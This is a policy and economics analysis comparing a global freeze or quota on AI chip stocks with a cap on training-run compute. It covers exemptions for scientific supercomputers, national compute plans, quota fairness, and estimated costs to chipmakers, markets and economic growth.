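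The most promising technical difference between scientific simulation and AI training is numerical precision. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits, while a 16-bit number carries three or four at most. Much scientific simulation needs 64 bits because it may repeat a calculation millions of times, and small rounding errors can build up until the result is useless. AI training tolerates rounding well and runs much faster with shorter numbers. The MIRI draft would let inspectors restrict the precision at which chips operate so they can tell the two apart.

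The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a standard set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. A companion test uses similar equations but allows lower precision for most of the work.

| Machine | 64-bit score, exaFLOP/s | Mixed-precision score, exaFLOP/s | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
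| Aurora (Illinois) | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |

The highest ratio TOP500 reports is 24.4, for a machine owned by the Japanese company SoftBank. A regulator could use the ratio as a rough sign of what a machine was built for. The newest AI chips increase the difference further, because Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit circuits from its B300 to make room for low-precision ones.

A government could exempt El Capitan on condition that it use only 64-bit arithmetic. Its peak speed at that precision is about 2.8 exaFLOP/s, a sixteenth of its 16-bit speed. Running at half that peak, it would take a little over eight days to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than two years to reach 10^26. This restriction could therefore enforce a high training cap on a large scientific machine, but it would do little to enforce one as low as MIRI's.

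LineShine has the same problem. If it could train a model at half its mixed-precision score, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days without any AI accelerators. Real training would probably be slower, since the benchmark behind that score is a simpler calculation. Still, it seems right that the MIRI draft covers machines based on what they can do rather than relying on a list of AI chips.

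A precision lock would also damage some of the science it is meant to protect. ECMWF moved its main forecasting model from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic in 2021, and in 2025 it began issuing forecasts from an AI model as well. Many research projects now combine simulation with AI, for example by training a small network to replace the slowest part of a climate model. Nvidia's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* features four projects, one of which is building AI for wireless networks. Nvidia has an interest in showing AI uses of its chips, but a machine shared by dozens of research groups is bound to have some AI projects.

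Inspectors could instead check each computing job. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use, network traffic and memory activity. That result comes from users who weren't trying to hide anything. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular modelling, and nobody has published how often they would raise a false alarm. If a centre ran 1,000 jobs in a week, software with 95 per cent accuracy would misclassify about 50. Inspectors would then have to examine those jobs by hand, or concentrate on the few large enough to matter.

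Job size would make it much easier to check compliance with a high training cap. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy all of El Capitan for 53 days, which its operators could hardly overlook. A run of 10^22 FLOP would take less than eight minutes on the full machine, so checks for a cap at that level would have to cover ordinary daily use.

### The next generation of machines

A scientific computer usually lasts five to seven years. Its replacement is normally many times faster, and that speed is the main reason for buying it. Sierra, El Capitan's predecessor at Livermore, had 17,280 older Nvidia chips, or about 2,200 H100-equivalents. Replacing it raised the laboratory's AI computing capacity twentyfold. Under a strict ceiling on the chip stock, the laboratory would have needed to obtain almost 42,000 H100-equivalents of allowance from elsewhere. Otherwise, it could have bought a newer, more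 efficient machine, but one with little more capacity than Sierra.

A chip limit could also apply to Japan's next main scientific supercomputer. The current one, Fugaku, uses only ordinary processors rather than AI chips. JST, the national science agency, reports plans for a successor around 2030, and the project's leaders said in 2025 that it would include Nvidia GPUs.

Scientific buyers would also suffer from higher prices, because their budgets are mostly fixed years in advance. A commercial developer can pass some of the cost on to customers, but a climate centre has to buy fewer chips. TOP500 (2026) found only 27 new systems on its November list of 500, by far the fewest on record. High prices for chips and memory may be part of the reason, though centres could also be waiting for new models. Exempting public science from the ceiling would use little capacity, but it wouldn't protect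 laboratories from prices set by commercial demand.

### What a training cap does to science

A training cap doesn't restrict simulations, because they don't set the parameters of an AI model. Some definitions could cause problems in borderline cases such as weather forecasting, where forecasters adjust their estimate of the current atmosphere until it fits the observations, using mathematics that resembles training. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad.

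Some of the largest scientific AI models exceed the MIRI draft's cap. EvolutionaryScale's 2024 protein model, ESM3, took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's 2025 DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of six operations per parameter for each unit of data. Weather models are far smaller. Google DeepMind's GraphCast took roughly 10^22 FLOP, about the level at which the draft starts to require approval.

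A cap at 10^25 FLOP or above would have stopped none of these. Under the MIRI draft, ESM3 and Evo 2 would need an exemption from the technical body. The draft lists drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling as research to encourage. Climate and materials models seem easy to exempt, but biology models are harder because one that can design useful proteins might also help somebody design a harmful one. The 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The scientific models most likely to need an exemption are therefore among those that regulators have most reason to examine.

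### The national plans that a stock limit would freeze

Many governments are trying to increase the computing power available in their own countries. The figures in this table come from announcements made in 2024 and 2025. Most are targets, which governments often revise, and they don't show how many chips were running in late 2026.

| Place | Announced target or delivery | Announced budget | Approximate size in H100-equivalents |
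| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | Up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each | €20 billion fund, public and private | 1.1 million |
| India | First target of 10,000 chips; about 38,000 available by late 2025 | About $1.25 billion over five years, for the whole AI Mission | Tens of thousands |
| United Kingdom | Twentyfold growth in public AI research computing by 2030 | Up to £2 billion | 110,000 |
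| United Arab Emirates | 1-gigawatt project on a planned 5-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 | Mainly company investment | More than 1 million for the first gigawatt |

The European figure is based on the assumption that the chips are as fast as Nvidia's B200. The British figure is scaled up from Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol whose 5,448 Nvidia chips made up most of the country's public AI capacity in 2025. The figure for the Emirates is the roughest, because it depends on which chips the operators install.

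These plans were at different stages. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories by June 2025, but it put off the formal call for bids until 2026. The EU had meanwhile chosen 19 sites for smaller "AI factories", many of them attached to existing supercomputers. A freeze early in 2026 would have come before anyone had bought chips for the gigafactories.

India had already passed its first target. Unusually, the government pays part of the rent when start-ups and researchers use chips owned by private Indian companies, rather than owning most of the chips itself. A freeze would leave the existing pool in place, but rents would rise, so the same subsidy would buy fewer hours of use.

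The Gulf projects are closer to commercial exports of computing power. OpenAI and other American companies are partners in the Abu Dhabi campus, and much of its capacity would therefore serve customers elsewhere. The projects also depend on US export licences. In November 2025, the US government approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. A limit on chip stocks would add an international restriction to the existing US one.

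Smaller programmes could be hit just as hard in proportion to their size. Canada set aside C$2 billion for AI computing in 2024. In the ranking IT Brief New Zealand describes, Canada's most powerful machine was telephone company TELUS's new system. Kazakhstan's new national system, which serves government, universities and businesses, ranked 86th in the world. Countries like these have only recently bought their first large machines.

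The form of the limit matters more to these plans than whether there is one. Plan A's fourfold annual growth would leave room for all of them, while the MIRI draft's optional production cap would leave little room for any that the Executive Council did not approve. The draft would also make it harder to build a chip industry. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but any sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of the Council, which at first means two rivals, the United States and China. India and the EU are both subsidising chip factories, and their equipment suppliers could need permission from both countries.

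### Present shares against quotas

A freeze at current holdings is the simplest rule, because nobody has to give up any chips. It also permanently leaves five US companies with 71 per cent of the stock. The alternatives all involve transfers. The next table shows the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 divided by population and by economic output, using approximate 2025 figures for both.

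| Place | Quota by population | Quota by GDP | Holdings or plans for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.7 million | 4.2 million | Five companies own about 11.4 million |
| China | 2.8 million | 2.7 million | Chinese companies own just over 0.8 million |
| European Union | 0.9 million | 2.9 million | 1.1 million planned in gigafactories |
| India | 2.8 million | 0.6 million | About 38,000 chips in the public programme |
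| United Kingdom | 0.14 million | 0.5 million | 0.11 million planned for public research |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.02 million | 0.08 million | More than 1 million planned |

Under quotas set by population, Colossus 2 alone would have more than twice the computing power allowed for the whole United States. Equal quotas for all 193 members of the United Nations would give each country about 83,000 H100-equivalents, and El Capitan would take up half of the American quota. No US government is likely to accept either system. Even quotas set by GDP would require American companies to give up more than 7 million H100-equivalents or place them under other countries' quotas.

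The countries that would gain from quotas would also disagree with one another. India's allowance is almost five times as large by population as by GDP, while the EU's is less than a third as large. China does well under either rule and badly under a freeze, which matters because no agreement can work without it. (The true gap is somewhat smaller, because the count of Chinese holdings is incomplete.)

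A country may also be unable to use its quota. India would need more than two gigawatts of power and a large number of new data centres to run 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Until it built them, the quota would mainly be useful to sell or lease, if the rules allowed trade. Selling or leasing a quota could still bring a poor country a lot of money.

Regulators would have to decide whose quota each chip counts against. If they counted chips by location, an American company's data centre in London would use British quota, which Britain might want to keep for its own researchers. If they counted by owner, the quota used by the Abu Dhabi campus would depend on who owned each rack. Location affects tax revenue and legal control more than everyday use, since someone in Delhi can use a chatbot that runs in Texas. But in a shortage, a government can protect the supply of computing power to its own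 hospitals and universities only if it has some authority over the chips.

Earlier treaties suggest that fixed shares cause resentment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits, allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers, and India has always refused to sign it because it considers the treaty discriminatory. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did better by giving developing countries ten extra years to comply. A chip agreement could similarly let countries with very few chips keep growing for a time. According to the population table, though, letting India alone grow to its quota would add 17 per cent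 to the world total.

### Whether a training cap is easier on latecomers

A high training cap would do most countries very little harm. They could keep buying chips, build their data centres and run any model they could obtain. Few have a developer whose training runs come near 10^26 FLOP, and a cap would stop the leading developers from using larger runs to get further ahead. The gigafactories would lose part of their purpose, since the European Commission wants to train very large models there, but their chips could serve European businesses instead.

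A cap at 10^24 FLOP, by contrast, would have ruled out Apertus, an open model covering more than 1,000 languages that Swiss universities trained on the Alps supercomputer in 2025. Training its 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft would forbid another country from making its own version but let American and Chinese companies keep selling the larger models they already had, which looks very much like locking in their advantage.

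Open models considerably soften the cap's effect on national compute plans. The draft's allowance for further training is enough to train an existing 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion tokens. If inspectors approved, a government that wanted better results in Tamil or Kazakh could do useful work within that limit. It could adapt someone else's model but could not retrain it from scratch on data of its own choosing. It would also depend on the open models available when the cap took effect, while the best proprietary models would stay with their owners.

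The lock-in should weaken as training methods improve. But if the MIRI draft's research controls stopped that improvement, latecomers would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted, which Scher and colleagues say might be decades.

On balance, a training cap set at 10^25 FLOP or higher still seems easier on latecomers than a freeze on chips. At 10^24 FLOP the comparison is less clear. A country that mostly wants AI services for its citizens would prefer the cap, because it could keep adding chips. A country that wants to control how its models are made might prefer a chip quota, because even 20,000 H100s can train a very large model if the law permits it.

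Besides its financial costs, the MIRI draft's approval rule would let American or Chinese inspectors stop a university in Bangalore or Edinburgh from training even a fairly small model. Other countries might be invited to the Council's discussions but would have no vote unless they joined it. They would have influence mainly because the agreement depends on them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

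### Objections from outside the United States and China

Ansari, of the University of Chester in Britain, argues that chip-importing states will resist any system that lets chip-producing states switch off hardware remotely. He considers this a political problem that better engineering can't solve. One suggestion is to require several governments' approval before anyone can disable a chip, but nobody has worked out a detailed design. Ansari also cites concerns about "AI protectionism" and American dominance.

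He also draws on research by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford, who divide countries into three groups by the chips in their public cloud data centres. Some countries have chips suited to training large models, the "Compute South" has chips better suited to running them, and the "Compute Desert" has neither. A training cap would take little from the Compute South in the short run, while a chip freeze would leave the Compute Desert without either kind of chip, and neither group would have much say in the rules.

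Governments have mostly spoken about access. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that AI governance had to include access for all, especially in the global South, which most lacked computing power and other resources. Britain's AI plan of January 2025 said the country should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". These statements suggest that freezing countries' shares of chips at present levels would meet opposition well beyond the chip industry. They are only indirect evidence of how the two governments would negotiate, because neither was responding to a proposed chip limit.

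Sastry and colleagues point out that control over computing power could also be used to spread AI development more widely, for example by giving more of it to countries that have little. The MIRI draft similarly offers access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reason to join. It doesn't specify how much access or who would pay, and a government deciding whether to give up its own data centre would need to settle those questions first.

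## Estimates of the total economic cost

Economists and investors have measured several parts of the AI boom, including data-centre construction, chip sales and share prices. Few of these figures directly measure what a limit would cost, because some of the money would go to other uses if it weren't spent on AI. The total cost also depends on how strict the limit is, which can matter more than whether it applies to chips or training runs.

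### Limits of equal effect

A fair comparison needs a chip limit and a training cap that slow AI progress by the same amount, because otherwise the result depends on how strict each policy is. Plan A's ceiling of fourfold growth a year would cost chip buyers almost nothing today, while the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, with its controls on research, could hold AI back for decades. Comparing these two would make training caps look far more expensive than chip limits, but comparing a complete freeze on chips with a cap at 10^27 FLOP would give the opposite result.

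The two strict caps that Barnett tested would each have ruled out about half of the innovations he studied, but he did not estimate what either would cost. There may be no published study that estimates the cost of both kinds of limit.

Governments could use a training cap to limit runs directly to the size of Grok-3, about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. To enforce the same limit through hardware alone, they would have to restrict each developer to about 60,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish such a run in six months. The five largest frontier developers used a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so they would lose about 95 per cent of their computing power, including the chips that serve their customers.

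A freeze at present levels would be much milder, but it would let the largest runs keep growing. In six months, the Colossus 2 site could complete a run of about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 25 times the size of Grok-3. Runs growing fivefold a year would take two years to increase that much. A freeze would still slow progress by leaving developers with fewer chips for experiments than they had planned, but a training cap at the frontier would restrict the largest models sooner.

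If governments want to limit how many AI agents are at work, no training cap can match a chip limit, because companies can run as many copies of an existing model as their chips allow. The two limits can therefore have equal effects only on a particular outcome, and the one that targets that outcome directly will usually look cheaper.

### Data-centre investment and economic growth

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expected to spend about $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt University paper (Ramzanali, 2026). That is about 2.2 per cent of US economic output, although the companies spend some of it abroad and some on things other than AI. The paper also cites an estimate that AI-related investment accounted for over 90 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025.

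That share overstates what the United States would lose under a freeze, because much AI hardware comes from Asia. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports when they calculate it. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of AI investment (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Niu (2026), of the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, reports that trade took 3.21 percentage points off that growth and links this to imported chips and servers. If American companies stopped buying Asian chips, investment and imports would both fall, so GDP would fall by less than investment.

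AI-related capital spending has risen by about 1.2 per cent of US GDP since early 2020, according to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*, compared with about 1.5 per cent during the internet boom of the 1990s. A freeze that reversed the whole increase would remove about $380 billion of spending a year. If half of that spending went on imports, which is only a guess, the direct loss of US production would be about $190 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of GDP.

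Some of the workers and materials would then move to other projects. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 per cent in the third quarter as data centres displaced home building. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that businesses cannot find construction workers and that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since early 2025. It also reports that computer prices, which had fallen for decades, were rising at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent.

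The cost of a freeze also depends on the state of the economy when it begins. Consumer prices rose 3.8 per cent in the year to October 2026, so the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was under pressure to restrain spending. A freeze would have reduced some of that spending and left more room for lower interest rates. The same freeze would do more damage in a recession, when displaced builders would have fewer jobs to move to.

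A freeze would stop most investment in new capacity, and a training cap would stop some of it. The cap's direct effect would be much smaller, since final training runs use less than a tenth of the computing power in operation, but developers would also order fewer chips. Developers use about 38 per cent of the world's capacity. If they account for a similar share of chip orders and cut those orders by a third, total demand would fall by about 13 per cent, though during a shortage other customers would take many of those chips. The fall could be considerably larger if the cap also made cloud companies doubt that AI would earn much.

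### Chipmakers' revenue

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. At that rate, data-centre sales would total about $430 billion a year. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the data-centre products, and smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses bought the rest. NVIDIA's net profit for the quarter was $65.3 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

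How much of this revenue would disappear depends partly on how long chips last. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts the life of top AI chips at five to eight years and calculates that, with constant output, the stock would reach about seven times annual production. At the 2025 rate of 13 million H100-equivalents a year, the stock would level off at about 91 million, compared with 53 million if chips lasted four years. The stock could therefore keep growing for many years under a production cap at that rate, and Nvidia could charge more for each chip.

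A freeze on installed chips would be far worse for chipmakers. Most installed chips are new, so few would wear out in the first three years. Sales would depend mainly on owners replacing working chips with ones that used less power or had faster memory.

Nvidia also has commitments to buy from its own suppliers. These reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mostly because of long-term contracts for memory. Nvidia expected to meet $69 billion of them by late January 2027 and another $203 billion in the following year. A freeze in late January would leave about $321 billion outstanding, equal to nearly five quarters of profit at the October rate, and would also end those profits. Nvidia could probably resell some of the memory or renegotiate the contracts, which would shift part of the loss to its suppliers.

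The cost to society is the deadweight loss, as in the earlier price model, and lost revenue is a poor measure of it. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75 per cent, so the chips cost only about a quarter of their revenue to make. If customers stopped buying, they would keep their money, so much of Nvidia's loss would be a transfer to them.

Under a training cap, Nvidia could sell most of the same chips for inference. It would lose some revenue from the expensive networking equipment that links chips for large training runs, and developers would order less from it.

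### Taiwan and South Korea

A freeze would cost Taiwan and South Korea more, relative to the size of their economies, than it would cost the United States. Taiwan exported about $640 billion of goods in 2025, roughly a third more than in 2024, according to its finance ministry. AI servers and chips drove most of that growth. Taiwan's economy produces about $900 billion a year, so a sudden fall in orders for these products could cause a recession there even if it had little measurable effect on the American economy.

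TSMC is less dependent on AI chips than Nvidia. It has said that AI accelerators brought in a little under a fifth of its 2025 revenue of about $122 billion. The share has probably risen since. TSMC could also offer the spare capacity to phone and computer makers, though not all at once. The companies that assemble AI servers would have fewer ways to replace lost sales.

South Korea's trade ministry counted about $173 billion of chip exports in 2025, nearly a quarter of the country's total. If Samsung and SK Hynix went back to making more ordinary memory, they would earn less from it, and part of phone buyers' gain would come at the two companies' expense.

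A training cap would hardly affect either country unless developers cut their chip orders. The effect of a production cap would be somewhere in between, because existing factories would keep producing at last year's level but those under construction might have nothing to make.

ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* reports the security argument that Taiwan's chip industry helps deter a Chinese attack because both China and the United States depend on it. Export controls weaken that deterrent by giving China less to lose. The argument applies less strongly to a worldwide limit, which would treat both countries alike, but such a limit would still make Taiwan's factories less valuable to everyone. Nobody can credibly estimate how much this would weaken the deterrent.

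### What export controls have cost

Export controls are the main case in which governments have deliberately stopped companies selling AI chips. Before the United States restricted sales in 2022, China provided 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). About a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre sales would be worth more than $100 billion a year at the late-2026 rate, but Nvidia's loss would be much smaller because, during a shortage, other customers buy the chips that don't go to China.

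When the US government required licences in 2025 for the H20, a chip designed for China, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. Its total revenue still rose that quarter because demand elsewhere was growing fast. ICLE quotes a similar finding by SemiAnalysis that chipmaking equipment companies replaced lost Chinese business with sales to other customers within a few quarters.

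In an earlier, less reassuring study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, published in 2024, Crosignani, Han and colleagues found that export controls cut the market value of affected American suppliers by about 2.5 per cent on average, or $130 billion in total. They found no evidence that suppliers replaced Chinese customers with companies at home or in friendly countries. The study covers many kinds of technology, mostly before the AI boom, so its results may differ because AI chips have since become so scarce.

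Neither result applies well to a worldwide chip freeze. Nvidia could sell elsewhere when it lost the Chinese market, but under a freeze it would have no other market. Export controls are more like a training cap than a freeze, because both take chips away from one group of users and leave others free to buy them.

### Share prices and debt

In November 2026, American voters backed many local limits on data centres and gave the Democrats large gains in Congress. Investors expected construction to slow, and on 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, was heading for a one-day loss of more than $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten around 30 per cent of the US data-centre capacity due to open in 2028.

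Shares in companies that sell chips fell much further than shares in the largest companies that own them. The main index of chip companies dropped by as much as 11.2 per cent and Nvidia by 9 per cent, while Amazon lost 2.5 per cent and Alphabet 2 per cent. This is consistent with the earlier price model, in which scarcity benefits the owners of installed chips, although Amazon's and Alphabet's large businesses outside AI may also have limited their losses. CoreWeave is an exception. It owns many chips, but its shares fell 12 per cent, probably because it had borrowed heavily to buy more.

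The market reacted differently two months earlier, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development and other industry leaders agreed. Chip shares fell around the world but recovered within about a week, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). His proposal was closer to a limit on frontier development than on hardware, so the contrast suggests that investors may fear hardware limits more. This evidence is weak because nobody had to act on his proposal and November brought other bad news. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reports that seven of the largest technology companies lost over $4 trillion in value in six weeks, but it also mentions the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive and growing doubts about AI companies' debts.

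A fall in share prices harms the wider economy when people spend less because they feel poorer. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a crash on the scale of the dot-com crash of 2000 could destroy $20 trillion of American household wealth. As a rule of thumb, households cut annual spending by about three cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. At that rate, a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $600 billion a year, or nearly 2 per cent of GDP. A $4 trillion fall in the value of shares would reduce it by at most $120 billion a year, since foreigners own some of the shares.

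Debt could spread the damage further. On 25 November, CoreWeave's bonds yielded almost 18 per cent, a sign that investors saw a serious risk of default, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). The cost of insuring against default by Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX also reached record highs. Pension funds and life insurers hold some of the industry's debt, often through private lenders. AI companies also invest in and buy from one another, so trouble at one can quickly reach the rest.

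A sudden chip freeze would affect these lenders differently depending on what they had financed. Loans secured on working chips might become safer as rents rose, while loans for unfinished data centres could become almost worthless. Under a training cap, data centres could still serve other customers, so lenders would suffer mainly if the cap damaged confidence in AI companies' growth. Governments could reduce the damage from either limit by announcing it well in advance, though this would also encourage companies to buy chips or train large models before the limit took effect.

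### Productivity forecasts and the cost of delay

Over a longer period, the largest cost of either limit would probably be the loss of goods and services that AI would have helped people produce. Forecasts of this extra output differ enormously.

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made one of the lowest estimates of AI's economic benefits. He estimated that AI could profitably take over about 4.6 per cent of the work in the US economy within ten years and cut the cost of that work by about 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, predicted in 2023 that AI could raise world output by 7 per cent over ten years and add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth once most firms had adopted it.

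Both forecasts predate the coding agents of 2026. Acemoglu's estimate of the share of work AI will affect looks low now that nearly half of software developers use AI every day, but his method is sound and can be repeated with a larger share. Goldman Sachs assumes that firms will reorganise their work around AI fairly quickly, but firms have often taken longer to adapt to new technologies.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small relative to its abilities, and that little direct evidence shows how much a given improvement in AI raises output. This lack of evidence affects cost estimates for training caps more than those for chip limits. A chip limit mostly withholds additional supply of a service that people already buy, so the service's price gives some indication of its value. There is no such price for the abilities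 that a training cap withholds, because no customer has used them yet.

Some models allow for much faster growth, because AI could eventually do most work and pay for its own expansion. *GATE* (2025) links investment in chips and software to the computing power available for training and inference, and links that computing power to how much work AI can automate. It treats training as a fixed cost that produces a model anyone can copy, and inference as a cost that rises with use. Its main quantities include total effective computing power, which is very close to what a chip stock limit would restrict, and the size of the largest training run, which is very close to what a training cap would restrict. An economist could hold each fixed in turn and compare the results. However, GATE was not designed to estimate the cost of delay, and its results would depend heavily on assumptions about how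 much work AI can automate.

### A three-year illustration

This calculation compares a three-year freeze on the installed chip stock with a three-year cap on training runs at the current frontier. It is an illustration rather than a forecast, and its values are assumed, including a constant world output of $120 trillion a year.

Investment, chip sales, share prices and AI's benefits overlap, so adding up the figures above would count many losses several times. Share prices, for example, already include the profits that investors expect from chip sales. The calculation therefore counts only the AI benefits that the world would lose and the resources that would stand idle while the economy adjusted.

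The first assumption is that, without a limit on AI, the technology would add a fixed percentage of world output each year. The low case is 0.1 per cent, the middle case 0.5 per cent and the high case 1.5 per cent. The low value is a little above Acemoglu's forecast, and the high one applies Goldman Sachs's American figure to the whole world. Because the benefits accumulate, the gain is twice as large in the second year as in the first and three times as large in the third, which makes the three-year total six times the first year's gain.

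The three cases assume that the freeze removes 40, 55 and 70 per cent of that gain. In the earlier price model, with an elasticity of 1.5 and factories that could triple the chip stock each year, a freeze would remove 42 per cent of the growth in the value of AI services in the first year and 68 per cent in the third.

By the earlier calculation, the training cap would slow improvement in the best models to 41 per cent of its old rate, so users would lose 59 per cent of the improvement. The effect on total benefits depends on how much of AI's new value comes from better frontier models rather than wider and cheaper use of existing ones. If frontier improvement provides 10, 25 or 60 per cent of the new value, the cap removes about 6, 15 or 35 per cent of the total gain.

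The final cost is adjustment. We assume that companies would otherwise have invested $700 billion a year in AI. The freeze stops 60, 75 or 90 per cent of this investment, and the cap stops 5, 15 or 40 per cent, mostly because developers order fewer chips. We also assume that 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the affected workers and equipment are idle for one year.

| Amounts in trillions of dollars over three years | Low | Middle | High |
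| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's benefits without a limit | 0.72 | 3.60 | 10.80 |
| Benefits lost under the chip freeze | 0.29 | 1.98 | 7.56 |
| Adjustment cost of the chip freeze | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| **Total for the chip freeze** | 0.33 | 2.11 | 7.88 |
| Benefits lost under the training cap | 0.04 | 0.54 | 3.78 |
| Adjustment cost of the training cap | less than 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| **Total for the training cap** | 0.05 | 0.57 | 3.92 |

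The chip freeze costs about seven times as much as the training cap in the low case, four times as much in the middle case and twice as much in the high case. The ratio falls because the high case assumes that most of AI's value comes from better frontier models, which the cap restricts most. Monitoring would add about $10 billion to the cost of either limit over three years if it cost 1 per cent of the rental value of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, an amount that is significant only relative to the cap's cost in the low case.

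A stricter cap could cost nearly as much as a freeze. If controls on research stopped training methods from improving, users would lose all of the frontier improvement instead of 59 per cent, and the cap would cost about $6.6 trillion in the high case. A milder chip limit could be as cheap as a cap. In the price model, a ceiling that let the stock of chips double in a year instead of tripling would reduce the first year's gain by about 17 per cent, close to the middle value for the training cap.

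The limits differ in effect because the freeze would let the largest training runs keep growing for about two years. To hold back frontier models from the start, governments would also have to break up the largest clusters, which would make the freeze more expensive.

The calculation also covers only three years, which probably makes the freeze look less costly relative to the training cap. Developers could start larger runs within months of a cap ending because they would already have the chips, whereas after a freeze the world would still have to build the missing capacity. A chip stock that would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year would be about a sixteenth of its expected size after three years. If the gap in AI's benefits then took another three years to close in equal steps, this would add about $1 trillion to the cost of the freeze in the middle case.

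### Whether the boom would end anyway

Some economists think AI investment is a bubble, and Ramzanali sets out the case for this view. If they are right, people would blame a limit for losses that would have happened anyway. J.P. Morgan expects $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure over five years and estimates that the industry would need $650 billion of annual revenue to justify it. Bain, a consulting firm, estimates that the industry would need $2 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $17 billion of revenue in 2025.

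Their revenue was growing very quickly, though, and by early 2026 each was reporting annualized revenue of about $19 billion. Nicholas Mersch, an investment analyst quoted by Investing News Network, argues that this boom differs from the dot-com era because customers are using the capacity as companies build it. The shortage of chips in 2026 supports his argument, but it doesn't show that customers will pay enough to cover the cost, since a company can run its chips at full capacity and still lose money.

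The estimated cost of a limit depends on what would have happened without it. If a crash had an even chance of happening anyway, only about half of the losses from a crash after a freeze would be attributable to the freeze. By late November 2026, the chip index had fallen more than 43 per cent from its June peak, with no national or international limit in force. A freeze could also make a later crash smaller, because companies would take on less debt before the crash.

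But a crash and a freeze have opposite effects on customers. After a crash, owners who can't pay their debts sell or rent out their chips cheaply. Ramzanali suggests that the US government could turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud service. Under a freeze, chips remain scarce and rents stay high. The bubble argument therefore reduces the cost to investors and builders much more than the cost to people who use AI. In the illustration, lost benefits make up most of the total, so even if every adjustment cost would have happened anyway, the middle estimate for the freeze would fall only from $2.1 trillion to $2 trillion. It would fall further if a crash also stopped companies from building the capacity assumed in the no-limit case.

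### Whether to count avoided harms

None of these estimates includes the harm that supporters hope a limit would prevent, possibly including a catastrophe, so the estimates alone can't show whether a limit is worthwhile.

The benefit can be included by estimating how much a limit would have to reduce the risk of disaster to justify its cost. If a disaster would cost one year of world output, or $120 trillion, then in the middle case the training cap would break even by making that disaster about half a percentage point less likely. The freeze would need a reduction of about 1.8 points. A disaster that killed a large part of humanity would be far worse than any loss of income, and someone who gave it even a small probability could justify much larger costs. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, showed in 2023 that the amount of risk worth accepting for faster growth depends heavily on how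 much people value extra income once they are rich.

People who disagree about these risks can still compare a chip limit with a training cap that slows dangerous AI equally, which makes this comparison especially practical. Both limits avoid roughly the same harm, so the cheaper one is better however large that harm is.

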